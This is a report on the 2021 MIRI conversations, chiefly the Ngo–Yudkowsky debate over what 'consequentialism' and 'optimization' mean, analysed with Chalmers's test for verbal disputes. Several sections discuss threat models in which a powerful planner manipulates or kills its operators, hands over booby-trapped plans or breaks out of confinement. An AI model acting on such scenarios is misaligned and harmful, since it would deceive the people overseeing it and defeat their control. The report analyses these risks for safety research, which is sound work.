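# Disagreements over consequentialism and optimization in the 2021 MIRI conversations

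## The conversations and how to tell a dispute about words from a dispute about facts

The 2021 MIRI conversations are a series of written debates about how hard it will be to make very capable artificial intelligence safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, hosted them from September to November. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, argued that the problem is extremely difficult and that the field was far from solving it. Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and several other researchers questioned his case, each for different reasons.

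The problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. The speakers mostly had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. They had no such system to examine in 2021, so they reasoned from general ideas about what thinking is and how training produces it. Much of that reasoning relied on words such as "consequentialism", "optimization" and "coherence", which the speakers did not always use in the same sense. This makes it hard for a reader of the logs to tell how much the participants disagreed about AI and how much they only used words differently.

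### Participants and format

Ngo had written a report on the safety of AGI from first principles. *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022) is an interview with him about the report and the debates with Yudkowsky. Christiano had argued since 2018 that AI would transform the world gradually. Shah wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of alignment research. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, moderated the exchanges with Ngo and contributed long comments. Ajeya Cotra, Beth Barnes, Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn and Rob Bensinger joined at various points.

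Most of the discussion took place live on Discord, a chat service, in sessions of about 90 minutes with a break between them. After the first sessions, Ngo and Soares wrote summaries in Google Docs, where Yudkowsky and others added corrections line by line. Bensinger writes in *2021 MIRI Conversations* that he edited and posted the logs, and that Matthew Graves helped with the formatting. The editing was light and consisted of fixing typos and a few confusing sentences, moving some messages so that replies followed questions, and removing the names of people who preferred not to be cited.

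Such a record has an unusual strength as evidence of what people believed, because it shows their claims before they have tidied them. On the first day, Ngo suggested that something like deontology, acting by rules instead of by results, comes naturally to minds. Within the hour he apologized for having put the claim far too generally. The weakness of such a record is that quickly typed phrases are poor substitutes for definitions. Yudkowsky also noted afterwards that he had arrived with points to make while Ngo had arrived with questions, so he can seem to dodge a question he answers an hour later. Any account of what a speaker meant by a word therefore has to draw on several passages.

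According to MIRI's index of the series, Ngo and Yudkowsky held their first two sessions on 5 and 8 September, with written follow-ups until 12 September. On 14 September they discussed Ngo's charge that Yudkowsky was making much the same mistake about consequentialism as he had made about recursive self-improvement, the idea of an AI that repeatedly redesigns itself. Christiano and Yudkowsky began a debate the same day on how abruptly AI would advance. They resumed it the following week, with Cotra taking part, and compared specific predictions between 19 October and 27 November. On 25 September Ngo set out his own views in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, which MIRI published with readers' comments, and he and Yudkowsky finished on 4 October with a session on scientific reasoning. Shah's exchange with Yudkowsky followed in November.

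MIRI published the last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, on its blog on 2 March 2022, along with the announcement of an open question session. The log includes a message from 25 November 2021 in which Bensinger quotes public comments on the second Ngo debate, so later contributors could read reactions to the earlier conversations.

Yudkowsky attached a request to the first log, asking anyone who summarized it to present his points as replies, not as his "main idea" or "key point". He explained that what he says depends heavily on what the other person doubts. He had spent earlier years defending the mere possibility of superintelligence and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. By 2021 the people around him tended to grant those claims and get stuck on other questions. He corrected Ngo's summaries for the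 same reason, and remarked that he would have been explaining different things if a different sort of sceptic had been leading effective altruism, a charitable movement to which many of his critics had ties.

"Consequentialism" fills many pages of the conversation logs, but Yudkowsky says this is because Ngo and others kept questioning it, so the amount of text about it doesn't show how much it contributes to his pessimism. A good objection to one of his replies may therefore defeat that reply and leave the rest of his case standing. Similarly, a critic who concedes one point to him has not conceded his conclusion.

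### The pivotal act

Ngo began the first session by asking what types of AI Yudkowsky was thinking about aligning. Yudkowsky described a scenario in which somebody builds AGI and anyone who has the code can scale it up to dangerously superhuman levels. In the best case, he thought, only a few groups will have the code for the first three months to two years. After that too many will have it, and one of them will scale it up and destroy the world. He argued that somebody must therefore use the interval to stop all the others from doing so. He knew of no way for people to do this without AGI, because if there were one they could use it now. So the first builders would have to use their AGI to do it, and align the AGI well enough that it carried out this one task without killing everybody.

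A pivotal act, as the participants used the term, is an action that prevents any later AI system from destroying the world. Yudkowsky's standard example was to build self-replicating, molecular-scale machines, release them into the open air, and have them melt all GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI systems. He told Ngo that he did not propose to do this. The machines would have to cope with the complexity of the world outside the laboratory, which would make the task much harder to align than the act he had in mind. He declined to name that act because it, too, was politically unacceptable at the time. The GPU example stands in for that act and indicates roughly how much power it would need.

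That power level matters to nearly every argument in the series. In the log of the first debate, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, Yudkowsky agreed that weak or narrow systems can be safe. He said a machine might learn to prove very hard theorems without becoming dangerous, and that if a machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would drop everything else to pursue it. But he could think of no pivotal act of that kind. He thought a useful AI would have to be noticeably better than any human at designing nanotechnology, because otherwise he could gather the smartest people alive to do the job. He also expected less than five years to pass between roughly human-level AGI and systems that could destroy the world if someone ran them on more hardware.

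Ngo was instead thinking about the first systems able to plan and do research beyond humanity's reach, and he repeatedly asked how far above human level an AI could go before it became dangerous. His own candidate for a pivotal act was to have an AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would need more alignment than the nanotechnology route, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo also mentioned two political candidates. AI might help monitor every AGI project so closely that the United States and China could work on a joint one without fear of a secret race, or it might produce arguments and demonstrations alarming enough to make world leaders hold back progress. Yudkowsky thought that governments would never agree to monitoring strict enough to work. He said that arguments strong enough to persuade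 world leaders would amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst domain in which to attempt alignment.

Ngo complained, with some justification, that the framing "builds in doom by default". Anyone who asks which single act will rescue the world has already assumed that nothing more ordinary will, and Ngo expected early AGI to bring wealth and scientific advances and to make people take the danger far more seriously. Yudkowsky thought many people were optimistic because they believed some less dangerous use of AGI would be enough, so he could hardly set the question aside. Ngo agreed to argue within the framing. He later said that differences over geopolitics probably explained part of their disagreement, but he preferred to discuss cognition, where he thought he had more to contribute.

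During the first break, Soares tried to state what Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about. He suggested it was whether systems able to perform a pivotal act would be using their outputs to optimize the future unless someone did serious technical work to prevent it. Ngo agreed that this question was decisive for the pivotal act of doing better alignment research, and perhaps for a few others, but not for most. His answer shows how easily the two could talk past each other even when they used no difficult words. A sentence about what "AGI" will do can be true of the nanotechnology designer Yudkowsky pictured but false of the research assistant Ngo pictured. Comparing their claims therefore requires knowing which system, at which level of ability, each was describing.

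### The elimination test

Philosophers have a method for disputes that may be caused by the words themselves. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) proposes, as a first approximation, that a dispute is verbal when the parties disagree about what an expression means and their apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from that. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People who disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel agree about every movement the two make, but the answer depends on what "going round" means. He does go round it if that means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its right side, behind it and at its left, because the two face each other throughout.

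James settled the matter by distinguishing two senses. That is often hard, because people can use a word competently without being able to define it. Chalmers therefore recommends the method of elimination, which does not depend on definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, and whose resolution would at least partly resolve the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute had substance, and they can continue with the clearer version. Otherwise, it was very probably verbal. If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, they ban that word too and repeat the process.

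Yudkowsky had given similar advice in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), borrowing the idea from a party game in which players must convey a word without saying it. In his example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. If they can't use the word "sound", one says that there are acoustic vibrations, the other says that nobody has an auditory experience, and both are right. He advised people facing a philosophical difficulty to try thinking without the troublesome term before trying to define it, and to describe "outward observables and interior mechanisms" instead.

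The test can have three outcomes when applied to the 2021 conversations. One is that the disagreement vanishes, as it does with the squirrel and the tree. In *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, Cohnitz (2020) describes the usual lesson drawn from this result, that the parties should declare the matter closed, though they may still need to clarify their terms.

The disagreement may instead remain as a difference in forecasts. *Taboo Your Words* also gives an example of this, in which two people call Socrates "human", but one expects him to die after drinking hemlock and the other expects him to live. Their conflict becomes visible once they stop using the shared word. On the first day, when explanation had stalled, Ngo took a similar approach and suggested that he and Yudkowsky compare their predictions for AI over the next few years. Forecasts about what happens after AGI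 are harder to use, because much of what Yudkowsky predicted concerned systems that nobody had built. He and Ngo could agree about every system of 2021 and still expect opposite things from a later one.

Two people may also agree on what their words mean and still disagree about which concept explains more. For such cases, Chalmers describes a version of his method called the subscript gambit. If two people dispute what freedom is, one introduces "freedom₁" for the ability to do what one wants and "freedom₂" for the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They no longer need to argue about which is really freedom, but they may still disagree about which one moral responsibility requires. Chalmers generally recommends asking which concept can play a given explanatory role instead of what a thing is. This method suits the MIRI conversations because "consequentialism" sometimes describes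 a plan and sometimes the mind that makes it. Ngo and Yudkowsky could label both senses, accept each as clear, and still disagree about which is more useful for understanding the first powerful AI systems. That disagreement should eventually show up in forecasts, but it can last a long time when both concepts fit everything observed so far.

Chalmers himself points out that the test can fail when a language has only one word for some basic idea. If English had a single moral term, banning it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, but that wouldn't show they had none. Yudkowsky's remarks in the first debate suggest a related worry. His usual terms had confused people, so he had already tried avoiding them with Ngo, and spoke instead of a search for inputs that score well after passing through some function. He reported that the paraphrase had not worked either. He compared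 this to teaching children that the order of addition makes no difference. One child sees it from 1 + 2 = 2 + 1, while another has to go through it again with apples and then with money. In his view, a person can repeat the new wording correctly and still fail to recognize the next instance. Agreement on a paraphrase is therefore weak evidence of a shared idea until both parties have sorted the same examples in the same way.

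Chalmers stresses that two people can have a verbal dispute over a sentence while two others have a factual dispute over the same one, depending on what each pair already agrees about. Yudkowsky could therefore have disagreed with Ngo mainly about a word and with Christiano about what would happen in the world, even where Ngo and Christiano rejected the same sentence of his.

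## Consequentialism: a property of the plan or of the mind that makes it

Moral philosophers call a theory consequentialist if it judges acts by their results. In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky used the word for a way of bringing about results, whether those results are good or bad.

Readers of Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion log were unsure what Yudkowsky meant by "consequentialism". When one asked, another commenter explained it as means-ends reasoning, or choosing policies by their predicted consequences, and guessed that Yudkowsky had coined the usage to draw an analogy. Moral consequentialists hold that people should base their actions on consequences, while Yudkowsky uses the term for systems that actually do so. In this sense, a burglar who plans carefully is much more of a consequentialist than a utilitarian philosopher who never gets anything done.

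The moral vocabulary still got in the way on the first day, when Ngo suggested that acting by rules might come naturally to minds. Ngo, Yudkowsky and Jaan Tallinn all commented on rule-following, but none of them was discussing which acts are right. Yudkowsky asked why, if Ngo was right, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. He answered that the world is complicated, so even a simple goal calls for complicated behaviour. A mind can cope by observing its surroundings and working out what to do, but a rule book would need a vast number of entries to do as well, because it would have to say what to do on each possible observation. Ngo agreed. Tallinn commented afterwards that rule-following has a different advantage, because other people find rule-followers easier to reason about and therefore easier to trust, and they accept some loss of competence in return.

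### The word in 2007

The same commenter traced the usage to *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, a 2007 post in which Yudkowsky compared three ways the distant results of an action can come to shape behaviour.

Natural selection is the slowest. A male squirrel that eats a nut today may have more offspring months later, after it has digested the nut, stored some of it as fat, survived the winter and found a mate. No squirrel can foresee all this. Natural selection works without foresight because it depends on actual outcomes, and animals with useful mutations leave more descendants. But a simple beneficial mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread through a population, so a nut tree would die before squirrels could evolve to know its location.

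Reinforcement learning is faster. An animal repeats behaviour similar to whatever brought it a reward, so evolution only has to supply the right reward. If a sensor in the stomach detects calories and strengthens the impulse to eat food that tastes like what the animal just ate, the animal will learn to eat well without knowing anything about reproduction. But it can't learn until it gets the reward.

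A brain that could accurately imagine consequences would not have to wait. Yudkowsky's example was an experiment with chimpanzees. The experimenter locks food in a transparent box, puts the key to that box in a second transparent box, and continues until there are five. Another five boxes form a similar series that does not lead to food. The chimpanzee then chooses between two keys, one for each series, and must work backwards from the food to choose the right one. Chimpanzees can learn to do this, and Yudkowsky called it "consequentialist reasoning, backward chaining from goal to action".

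He was therefore already using the word for two very different things, since he applied it to DNA, which has no mind, in the title and to a way of thinking in the passage on chimpanzees.

One reader made fun of Yudkowsky's remark that DNA embodies truths that baffle a squirrel's brain. The reader wrote that a dropped brick moves exactly as the physics of curved spacetime requires, which would take a human half an hour to calculate, so bricks should be professors of physics. The joke illustrates a difficulty in classifying things by their results. A brick reaches the ground from almost any starting point, but nobody would call gravity a planner. The important difference seems to be how something responds to obstacles. A brick lands on a table in its way and stays there, while a squirrel heading for a nut goes around it.

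### The outcome pump

By 2021 Yudkowsky preferred a more abstract description. He told Ngo that a consequentialist system "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". A path through time is the series of events that would follow from a given output. If *r(x)* is the result of an output *x*, and *s* is a function that scores results, the system finds an *x* for which *s(r(x))* is high. The description does not specify how the system finds it.

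Yudkowsky tried to explain this with an imaginary device that has no mind. His 2007 post *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* had introduced such a device, the Outcome Pump, a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. A user can also make a reset more or less likely for different outcomes. If an outcome would ordinarily have probability *p*, and the device resets with probability *q* whenever that outcome occurs, the user's chance of ending up with it is proportional to *p*(1 − *q*). Suppose the device resets 99% of the time when a fair coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails. Heads then has a weight of 0.5 × 0.01 and tails a weight of 0.5 × 0.99, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

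In the post, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The user holds up her photograph and sets the device to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The device also has a regret button, and it almost always resets time if somebody presses that button. The button is meant to ensure that the user is content with the outcome, but the device only favours outcomes in which nobody presses it, including one in which a burning beam crushes the user before he can reach it.

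Yudkowsky wrote the post to show that a wish omits most of what the person making it cares about. In May 2024 he added a note complaining that people were citing it as a claim that AI would fail to understand human values, and pointing out that the example contains no AI. In 2021 he used the device differently, to argue that the danger of an output does not depend on what kind of thing produced it.

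Yudkowsky asked Ngo to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. If a design for nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine may well emit that design. It needs no malice or desire to do so. The output is dangerous because of what it would cause. Yudkowsky concluded that the strength of a search makes it dangerous, and that how the search proceeds matters much less.

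Yudkowsky granted that even a superintelligence would be weaker than the time machine. The machine could pick the winning ticket in a truly random lottery, while a superintelligence would have to rig the draw. But people who imagine a clever AI tend to make it overlook things, as an author does with a character in a story. They are less likely to do this if they ask how a time machine would get its paperclips. A superintelligence should do at least as well as any strategy they can think of. He admitted that the comparison had not helped many people.

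The outcome pump shows that an output can be harmful without a motive behind it. The inference from this to real AI systems is less secure, because the pump is stipulated to account for every physically possible outcome, while engineers might build a real planner that covers only a narrow range of outputs. Ngo asked why a strong search should not have such limits or blind spots. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how hard the training process pushes for results. Difficult tasks contain many smaller problems, and he expected training to find patterns that solve all of them together before it found a separate solution for each. The outcome pump provides no evidence for this prediction about training.

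### Soares's restatement

Soares suspected that Ngo had not taken in some of Yudkowsky's points, so on 12 September he wrote notes restating them. His heading for the first was "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition".

He first observed that saving the world looks hard and probably requires a long series of clever actions that force history into a narrow range of outcomes. He then imagined that somebody hands us a plan that is supposed to have this kind of power, such as a plan to gain wealth and acclaim by founding a technology company. The plan may be bad and fail, as most such plans do. But if it would succeed virtually every time, whatever obstacles arose, it must contain instructions for dealing with them. It might, for instance, explain how to recognize competitors, analyse their psychology with superhuman skill and put pressure on their weak points.

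Soares argued that these features make the plan frightening and that they are in the text no matter who or what wrote it. A reader need not assume that the author was pursuing objectives. A powerful plan needs ways to correct its course to stay on target, but this requirement doesn't limit what the target can be.

Soares used "Eliezer!consequentialism", after Yudkowsky's first name, for the property a plan or other output has if it steers events to a particular outcome, whatever produced it. A more descriptive label is consequentialism of the plan. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted the restatement, since his recorded reply to the notes praised a later passage comparing a powerful plan to a laser and did not correct the definition.

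The argument concerns only plans that work, so it leaves open whether any given AI will produce one. It does cover plans that people review at every stage. Soares anticipated that suggestion and answered that an AI and its human reviewers together still make up a "plan" in his sense if they succeed. By that standard the Apollo programme was strongly consequentialist too, because it overcame repeated obstacles and put people on the Moon. Nobody could have judged whether to fear the programme from that property alone. They would also have needed to know who or what set its target, which brings back questions about the system that does the planning.

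A reader of Ngo and Yudkowsky raised a related point. Saying that something funnels history into a narrow range implies that a wider range was possible, but the world takes only one course. The reader asked whether the other possibilities belong to an observer's picture of the world or to the system's own, and proposed using "outcome pump" for anything that reliably gets results by an observer's standards and "consequentialist" only for systems that consider and compare options internally. Yudkowsky asked the reader to forget about the second category and think only about powerful outcome pumps. "Understand the work before understanding the engines", he wrote. He allowed an exception for when people point out that a human once did some piece of work without the dangerous behaviour he predicts. He agreed that explaining such a case requires looking at the human "engine", but he did not expect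 that engine's peculiarities to recur in more general systems. The exception matters for the debate with Ngo because Ngo was asking about systems only somewhat more capable than people, and thought that human peculiarities might well survive in them.

Yudkowsky and Soares continued to speak this way in a later book. Lawfare reports that they describe a chess engine as "wanting" to win when it defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. They use the word because of how the engine plays. Someone who reserves "wanting" for creatures with feelings can reword the sentence without losing any meaning. But rewording it does not settle whether a system trained to win at chess would do anything outside the game in order to win.

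### Ngo's planner

Ngo thought "consequentialism" should describe the system that makes the plan. In his summary of 10 September, he defined it as problem-solving skill together with the use of that skill to choose actions that achieve goals. This report uses the term "consequentialism of the agent" for this sense. According to Ngo, a system that has the skill but doesn't use it this way does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist.

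Ngo had started from the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see and recognizes objects without picking whichever answer would serve a purpose. He asked why a planning system could not produce plans in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is a path through time to some outcome, so any system that produces good plans is doing consequentialist work. He added that someone who wants plans that do not lead to high-scoring outcomes might as well lie on the ground and twitch at random. If they would prefer some other outcome to the results of twitching, he argued, then steering towards it is optimization.

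This defends the definition but makes it apply to nearly everything. A soup recipe also leads to an outcome that the cook prefers to the result of random movement. To argue that consequentialist plans are dangerous, Yudkowsky needed to add something about degree, and he did so later in the session. He joked that he could easily build an AI whose high-level plan for saving the world was a one-line message telling Richard to go and save it. That program is perfectly safe because it has done no work to find a plan. In his view, the danger depends on how hard a system has to work to find one.

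Ngo then gave the more precise example of a planner that receives a goal and a description of an imaginary situation, and returns a plan for reaching the goal from there. The plan would achieve the goal if somebody carried it out in that situation, but the planner isn't trying to achieve anything in its own real situation. Ngo contrasted this planner with a system that chooses what to say in order to reach its own goals.

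Yudkowsky accepted that one could coherently describe such a planner and try to build it, and that it might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he cautioned that training a system on imaginary problems might not produce one that cares only about imaginary problems, just as natural selection for reproductive success did not produce animals that consciously aim at it. He added that a plan that would kill or mentally corrupt the operators in the imagined situation might do the same to the real people who read it.

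Yudkowsky then argued that even the gain he had granted could easily be lost, because giving the planner a description of the real world, with no other change, would turn it into the dangerous system that everyone was worried about. Soares said that some listeners would still see a difference between a system that describes plans and one that carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that the planner was only "one line of outer shell command" away from being a "Big Scary Thing". He meant that anybody could connect the planner to the world with a trivial piece of code.

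The table applies both definitions to the examples. Ngo did not classify the time machine himself, so its entry in the last column follows from the wording of his definition.

| System | Consequentialism of the plan | Consequentialism of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time machine that yields whatever leads to more paperclips | Yes, since its outputs steer events towards paperclips | No, since it has no problem-solving skill to use |
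| Planner that solves only hypothetical situations | Yes, since its plans would reach the goal in the situation described | No, since it does not choose its answers in order to achieve anything |
| The same planner, given the real situation | Yes | Disputed |
| Agent acting for itself | Yes, to the extent that its plans work | Yes |

Both men could agree to three of the four rows. The remaining row depends on how the planner scores its candidate plans. It might score each plan by what would happen if somebody carried it out. Persuasive wording then doesn't raise the score, because the scoring assumes that someone will follow the plan. If the planner instead scores each plan by what would happen once the text appeared on a screen, a plan that nobody follows scores badly, and wording that persuades the reader scores well.

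Giving the planner a real situation does not change how it scores plans, so in that respect Ngo's distinction holds up against Yudkowsky's argument. But it does make the contents of the plan apply to real people. If the plan reaches its goal through something terrible in step forty, and the operators follow it, the terrible thing happens even though the planner did nothing to persuade them. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against anyone who relies on the planner's detachment from the world to make the contents safe. It is weaker as an argument that the planner would deceive its readers, because for that claim he has to rely on his doubt that training would produce the harmless way of scoring.

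### The exchange about one per cent

Ngo then suggested that a plan might have a component that helps whoever carries it out and a component that works against them. He granted that the two do not differ in type and cannot be separated, but he thought that training could make the harmful one much smaller. One example he had in mind was a system that is only allowed to give a short outline of its plan. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and hoping to keep the good part. He said that for the paperclip time machine, making paperclips and deceiving the people next to it are not separate activities, because both are outputs that lead to paperclips.

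Ngo replied that the division did not have to be fundamental. Moving and thinking are not fundamentally different kinds of action for humans either, he said, but evolution has made them largely separate in us. He agreed that we can say little about how extremely advanced systems work and have to reason from the task they perform. But he was asking about the first systems to surpass humans, and whether people could train one to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating those who would carry out the plan.

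Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs nanomachines is lethal even if it spends only 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. For the system not to be lethal, he argued, that fraction would have to be so small that the system never finished working out how to kill them.

How dangerous 1% would be depends on the total effort. If a design took the equivalent of a million hours of human thought, 1% would be 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person working full-time on how to murder the staff. If the system were only slightly better than a good scientist and could only print a page of text, 1% of its effort might amount to a few clumsy attempts that its overseers would notice. Yudkowsky was again picturing a designer of nanomachines, and Ngo a system only just beyond human ability. They disagreed here because they assumed systems of different power, and no definition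 of consequentialism would have settled that.

Ngo summarized Yudkowsky's view as being that no training regime would lead to the 99% and 1% split. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only the training regimes people would come up with first, in the short time before somebody else destroyed the world. He said that someone with a textbook from the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He also thought hope might come from better methods that he didn't know about.

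### Tools, agents and readers' objections

In a January 2022 blog post, *Practically-a-book review*, Scott Alexander recast the debate as a question about tool AIs, which answer questions or suggest plans and leave people to act on them, and agents, which act to reach goals (Alexander 2022). In Alexander's account, Yudkowsky doubts that the distinction will hold as systems become more sophisticated, and fears that people who only want very effective minds to do useful work for them will create a malevolent one by accident.

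The new vocabulary is easier for an outsider, but it blurs distinctions that the original exchange had begun to make. "Tool" may mean that a human carries out the plan, that the system does not choose its words for their effect on the reader, or that it considers only a narrow range of options. Yudkowsky's remark about one line of code is a good objection to relying on the human in the loop. It is much weaker against a system that considers only a narrow range of options, because connecting the system to the world does not widen that range.

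By then, readers of Ngo and Yudkowsky had raised some of the best objections in comments on LessWrong, a forum where the log also appeared. One reader accepted that if an AI can make good plans for the real world, someone foolish will run it unsafely. But Yudkowsky also seemed to claim that nobody could easily run it safely, even by asking only for plans that would succeed if people executed them. The reader could not find an argument for this stronger claim.

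Other readers supplied several. One reader, drawing on the lesson of the burning building, argued that somebody has to turn the request into a precise criterion, which will leave out things that people care about. A narrow request may be safe but will probably be too weak for a pivotal act. A second reader distinguished two kinds of accident. The system might deliver a booby trap that looks like the plan its operators asked for, or it might break out of confinement while it was still supposed to be working on the plan. The booby trap is a danger only if the system is not really trying to do what its operators asked, or if they cannot check its work. Asking only for plans does not deal with the risk of a breakout, which remains even if the operators understand every plan they receive.

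The first reader was not satisfied. If people reward a system for competent answers for as long as they can understand the answers, everyone in the debate expects the competence to carry over to questions beyond human understanding. The reader asked why respect for human values would not carry over too if people also rewarded that, since humans pick up values from their surroundings as easily as they pick up knowledge. The reply was that almost any sufficiently complex long-term reward encourages competence, while very few rewards encourage the right values. The reader then moved towards Yudkowsky's side and suggested that imperfect rewards may produce good behaviour only while a system is weak compared with its teachers. The reader noted that people who acquire a great deal of power often turn against their society's values too.

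That exchange supports Yudkowsky's case against the hope that good training would make a very powerful planner safe. It does not address another commenter's objection that there must be a range of ability in which an AI can do superhuman work on alignment but cannot perform a pivotal act directly. The commenter did not know whether developers would pass through this range too quickly to use it. Several proposed safety methods trade some capability for safety, and if they work, some systems that can help may be unable to take over. This is close to what Ngo had been saying, and it does not depend on what "consequentialist" means.

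### The dispute without the word

The elimination test requires restating both positions without the word "consequentialist", or "agent", "tool" and "wanting", which are ambiguous in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares then say that a plan that reliably brings about an unlikely outcome must contain ways of overcoming obstacles, some of which may be people, no matter what wrote the plan. Ngo says that a system could produce such plans without choosing its words for their effect on readers.

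These statements are compatible, and neither man rejected the other's. Soares guessed that Ngo understood the argument about plans, and perhaps accepted it, but disagreed with the next step, that only plans of this strength could save the world. Yudkowsky had called Ngo's planner a coherent idea. Insofar as they disagreed about whether the planner is "really" a consequentialist, their dispute was verbal, of the kind Chalmers describes.

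One of the two remaining disagreements is about how much safer Ngo's planner would be. Yudkowsky thought the gain was marginal and that people would greatly overestimate it, since the planner's plans could themselves be dangerous and anyone could point it at the real world. Ngo thought the gain might be large for the systems that matter most, the first to surpass humans. The answer depends on how well people can check a plan before following it, and on whether the planner's owners resist connecting it directly to the world.

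The other disagreement is about whether the training that developers actually use would produce such a planner. Ngo suggested comparing how much extra reward a system gets from starting to model humans with how much it gets from becoming better at engineering. If modelling humans brings little reward, he expected training to produce little of it. Yudkowsky answered that humans gained their evolutionary advantage from chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, not from building nuclear power plants, and that the ability to build power plants came along with those skills. When Ngo wrote up his views later in the month, he drew on the history of AI instead, observing that chess and several other "grand challenges" had turned out to require far less general systems than people had expected.

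## Search and optimization: what counts as optimizing

Yudkowsky held that the strength of a search makes it dangerous, whatever carries it out. On 8 September, Ngo asked about particular cases, including a cat and a poet, to find out what Yudkowsky meant by "search". Ngo used the word to mean considering many possibilities, but Yudkowsky also applied it to an animal that may consider none when it acts, if earlier trial and error has shaped it to reach the right result.

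### The visual cortex, the cat and the poem

Ngo and Yudkowsky largely agreed about the visual cortex. Ngo called its work pattern recognition, and Yudkowsky thought it probably did little searching, though he remarked that no animal has only a visual cortex. He suspected that the temporal lobes do something more like search, where the brain may look for the most plausible explanation of what the eyes see. People sometimes do this consciously when they guess what an object is, notice a problem with the guess and try to fix it. This kind of search is for what is true, but a cat also has to work out what to do.

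Yudkowsky said a cat must find movements that end with it catching the mouse. Ngo wondered whether the motor cortex, which helps control movement, was the visual cortex in reverse. The visual cortex turns the firing of many cells in the retina into a simple message such as "that is a cat", and the motor cortex turns one such as "grab that cup" into the firing of many motor neurons. If so, most of the cat's consequentialism should lie between the two. Yudkowsky disagreed, partly because he believed the motor cortex passes signals to the cerebellum, but he suspected he also disagreed with the underlying idea. He regarded the whole cat as the consequentialist, because it ends up with the mouse even when its surroundings vary.

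Yudkowsky explained that a cat's consequentialism lies in "bits and pieces" all over the animal. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, many parts of its brain change slightly. The next time it sees a mouse, those parts respond much as a person looks up a stored answer, without any obvious comparison of alternatives. Their responses all help to catch the mouse because past successes and failures adjusted them, and because evolution produced a brain that such events adjust. Somebody who inspected each neuron might find no search in any of them, but would be wrong to conclude that the cat's behaviour isn't directed at catching mice. Yudkowsky added that if missing a mouse does not change the visual cortex, the visual cortex is not part of this feedback loop.

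Ngo took from this that animals have three levels of consequentialism: evolution, reinforcement learning and planning, much the same three that Yudkowsky had compared in 2007. Yudkowsky accepted the three ingredients but not the word "levels". He spoke of evolution and the rules it had built into animals, such as those for learning and planning, because they once helped the animals' ancestors reproduce. He didn't say why he rejected the word, but his corrections to Ngo's summary suggest he thought it implied three separate layers, whereas he saw learning and planning as products of evolution. He changed Ngo's description of evolution from "one source" of consequentialism to "the ultimate" source, and relabelled reinforcement learning a "secondary outcome of evolution".

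Ngo next gave the example of a poet who writes line by line. The poet may plan only a few words ahead, yet a long poem can end up highly optimized as a whole. Ngo asked whether this was a central case of planning. Yudkowsky replied that planning is only one way to succeed at search, and that to understand alignment it is better to think about the search than the details of the planning. This did not help Ngo much, because he thought of search as considering many possibilities, and the poet might have considered only a couple.

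Yudkowsky's account of the cat would also explain the poem, though he did not apply it there. Years of reading and discarded drafts have shaped the poet's sense of what should come next, so the poet may need to try only two words. If so, counting the options a system considers while acting is a poor way to judge how much search went into its behaviour.

Ngo then asked whether a footballer dribbling a ball down the field counts as searching, and whether Yudkowsky separated selection from control, as the researcher Abram Demski had. Yudkowsky moved on to his paperclip time machine and did not answer directly anywhere in their log. He counted the whole cat because it reaches similar results in varied surroundings, so he would presumably have counted the footballer too.

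### Optimization power in bits

Demski's distinction starts from a measure that Yudkowsky had proposed in his post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The measure needs a set of possible outcomes and an ordering of them from worse to better. If there are *N* possible outcomes, and *n* of them are at least as good as the one that occurred, then

optimization power = −log₂(*n*/*N*) bits.

The fraction *n*/*N* is the chance that an outcome picked at random would be at least as good. Each further bit of optimization halves that chance, so an outcome that only one in a million would match or beat represents about 20 bits.

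Suppose two robots chase a toy mouse across a floor of 1,024 tiles. Each makes a single jump, and landing closer to the mouse is better. The first robot is a planner that uses a model of the room to predict where each possible jump would land, compares all 1,024 results and chooses the best. The second has only a reflex, tuned by thousands of practice jumps, that responds to the camera image without comparing possible jumps. If both land on the mouse's tile, each has hit the best 1 in 1,024 and scores −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. If the mouse is away from the edges of the floor and either robot lands on a tile next to it, five tiles are at least as good (the mouse's own and the four beside it), so that robot scores about 7.7 bits.

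The measure gives both robots the same number because it depends only on the outcome and the ordering. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that the same output is equally dangerous whatever produced it. But someone deciding whether to trust the robots would want to know how they work. If somebody turns the camera round, the reflex may send its robot to a tile halfway down the ordering, which scores only 1 bit. The planner can still score 10 bits if its model includes the camera's new position. A score from one jump doesn't show this difference, but scores from many altered rooms would.

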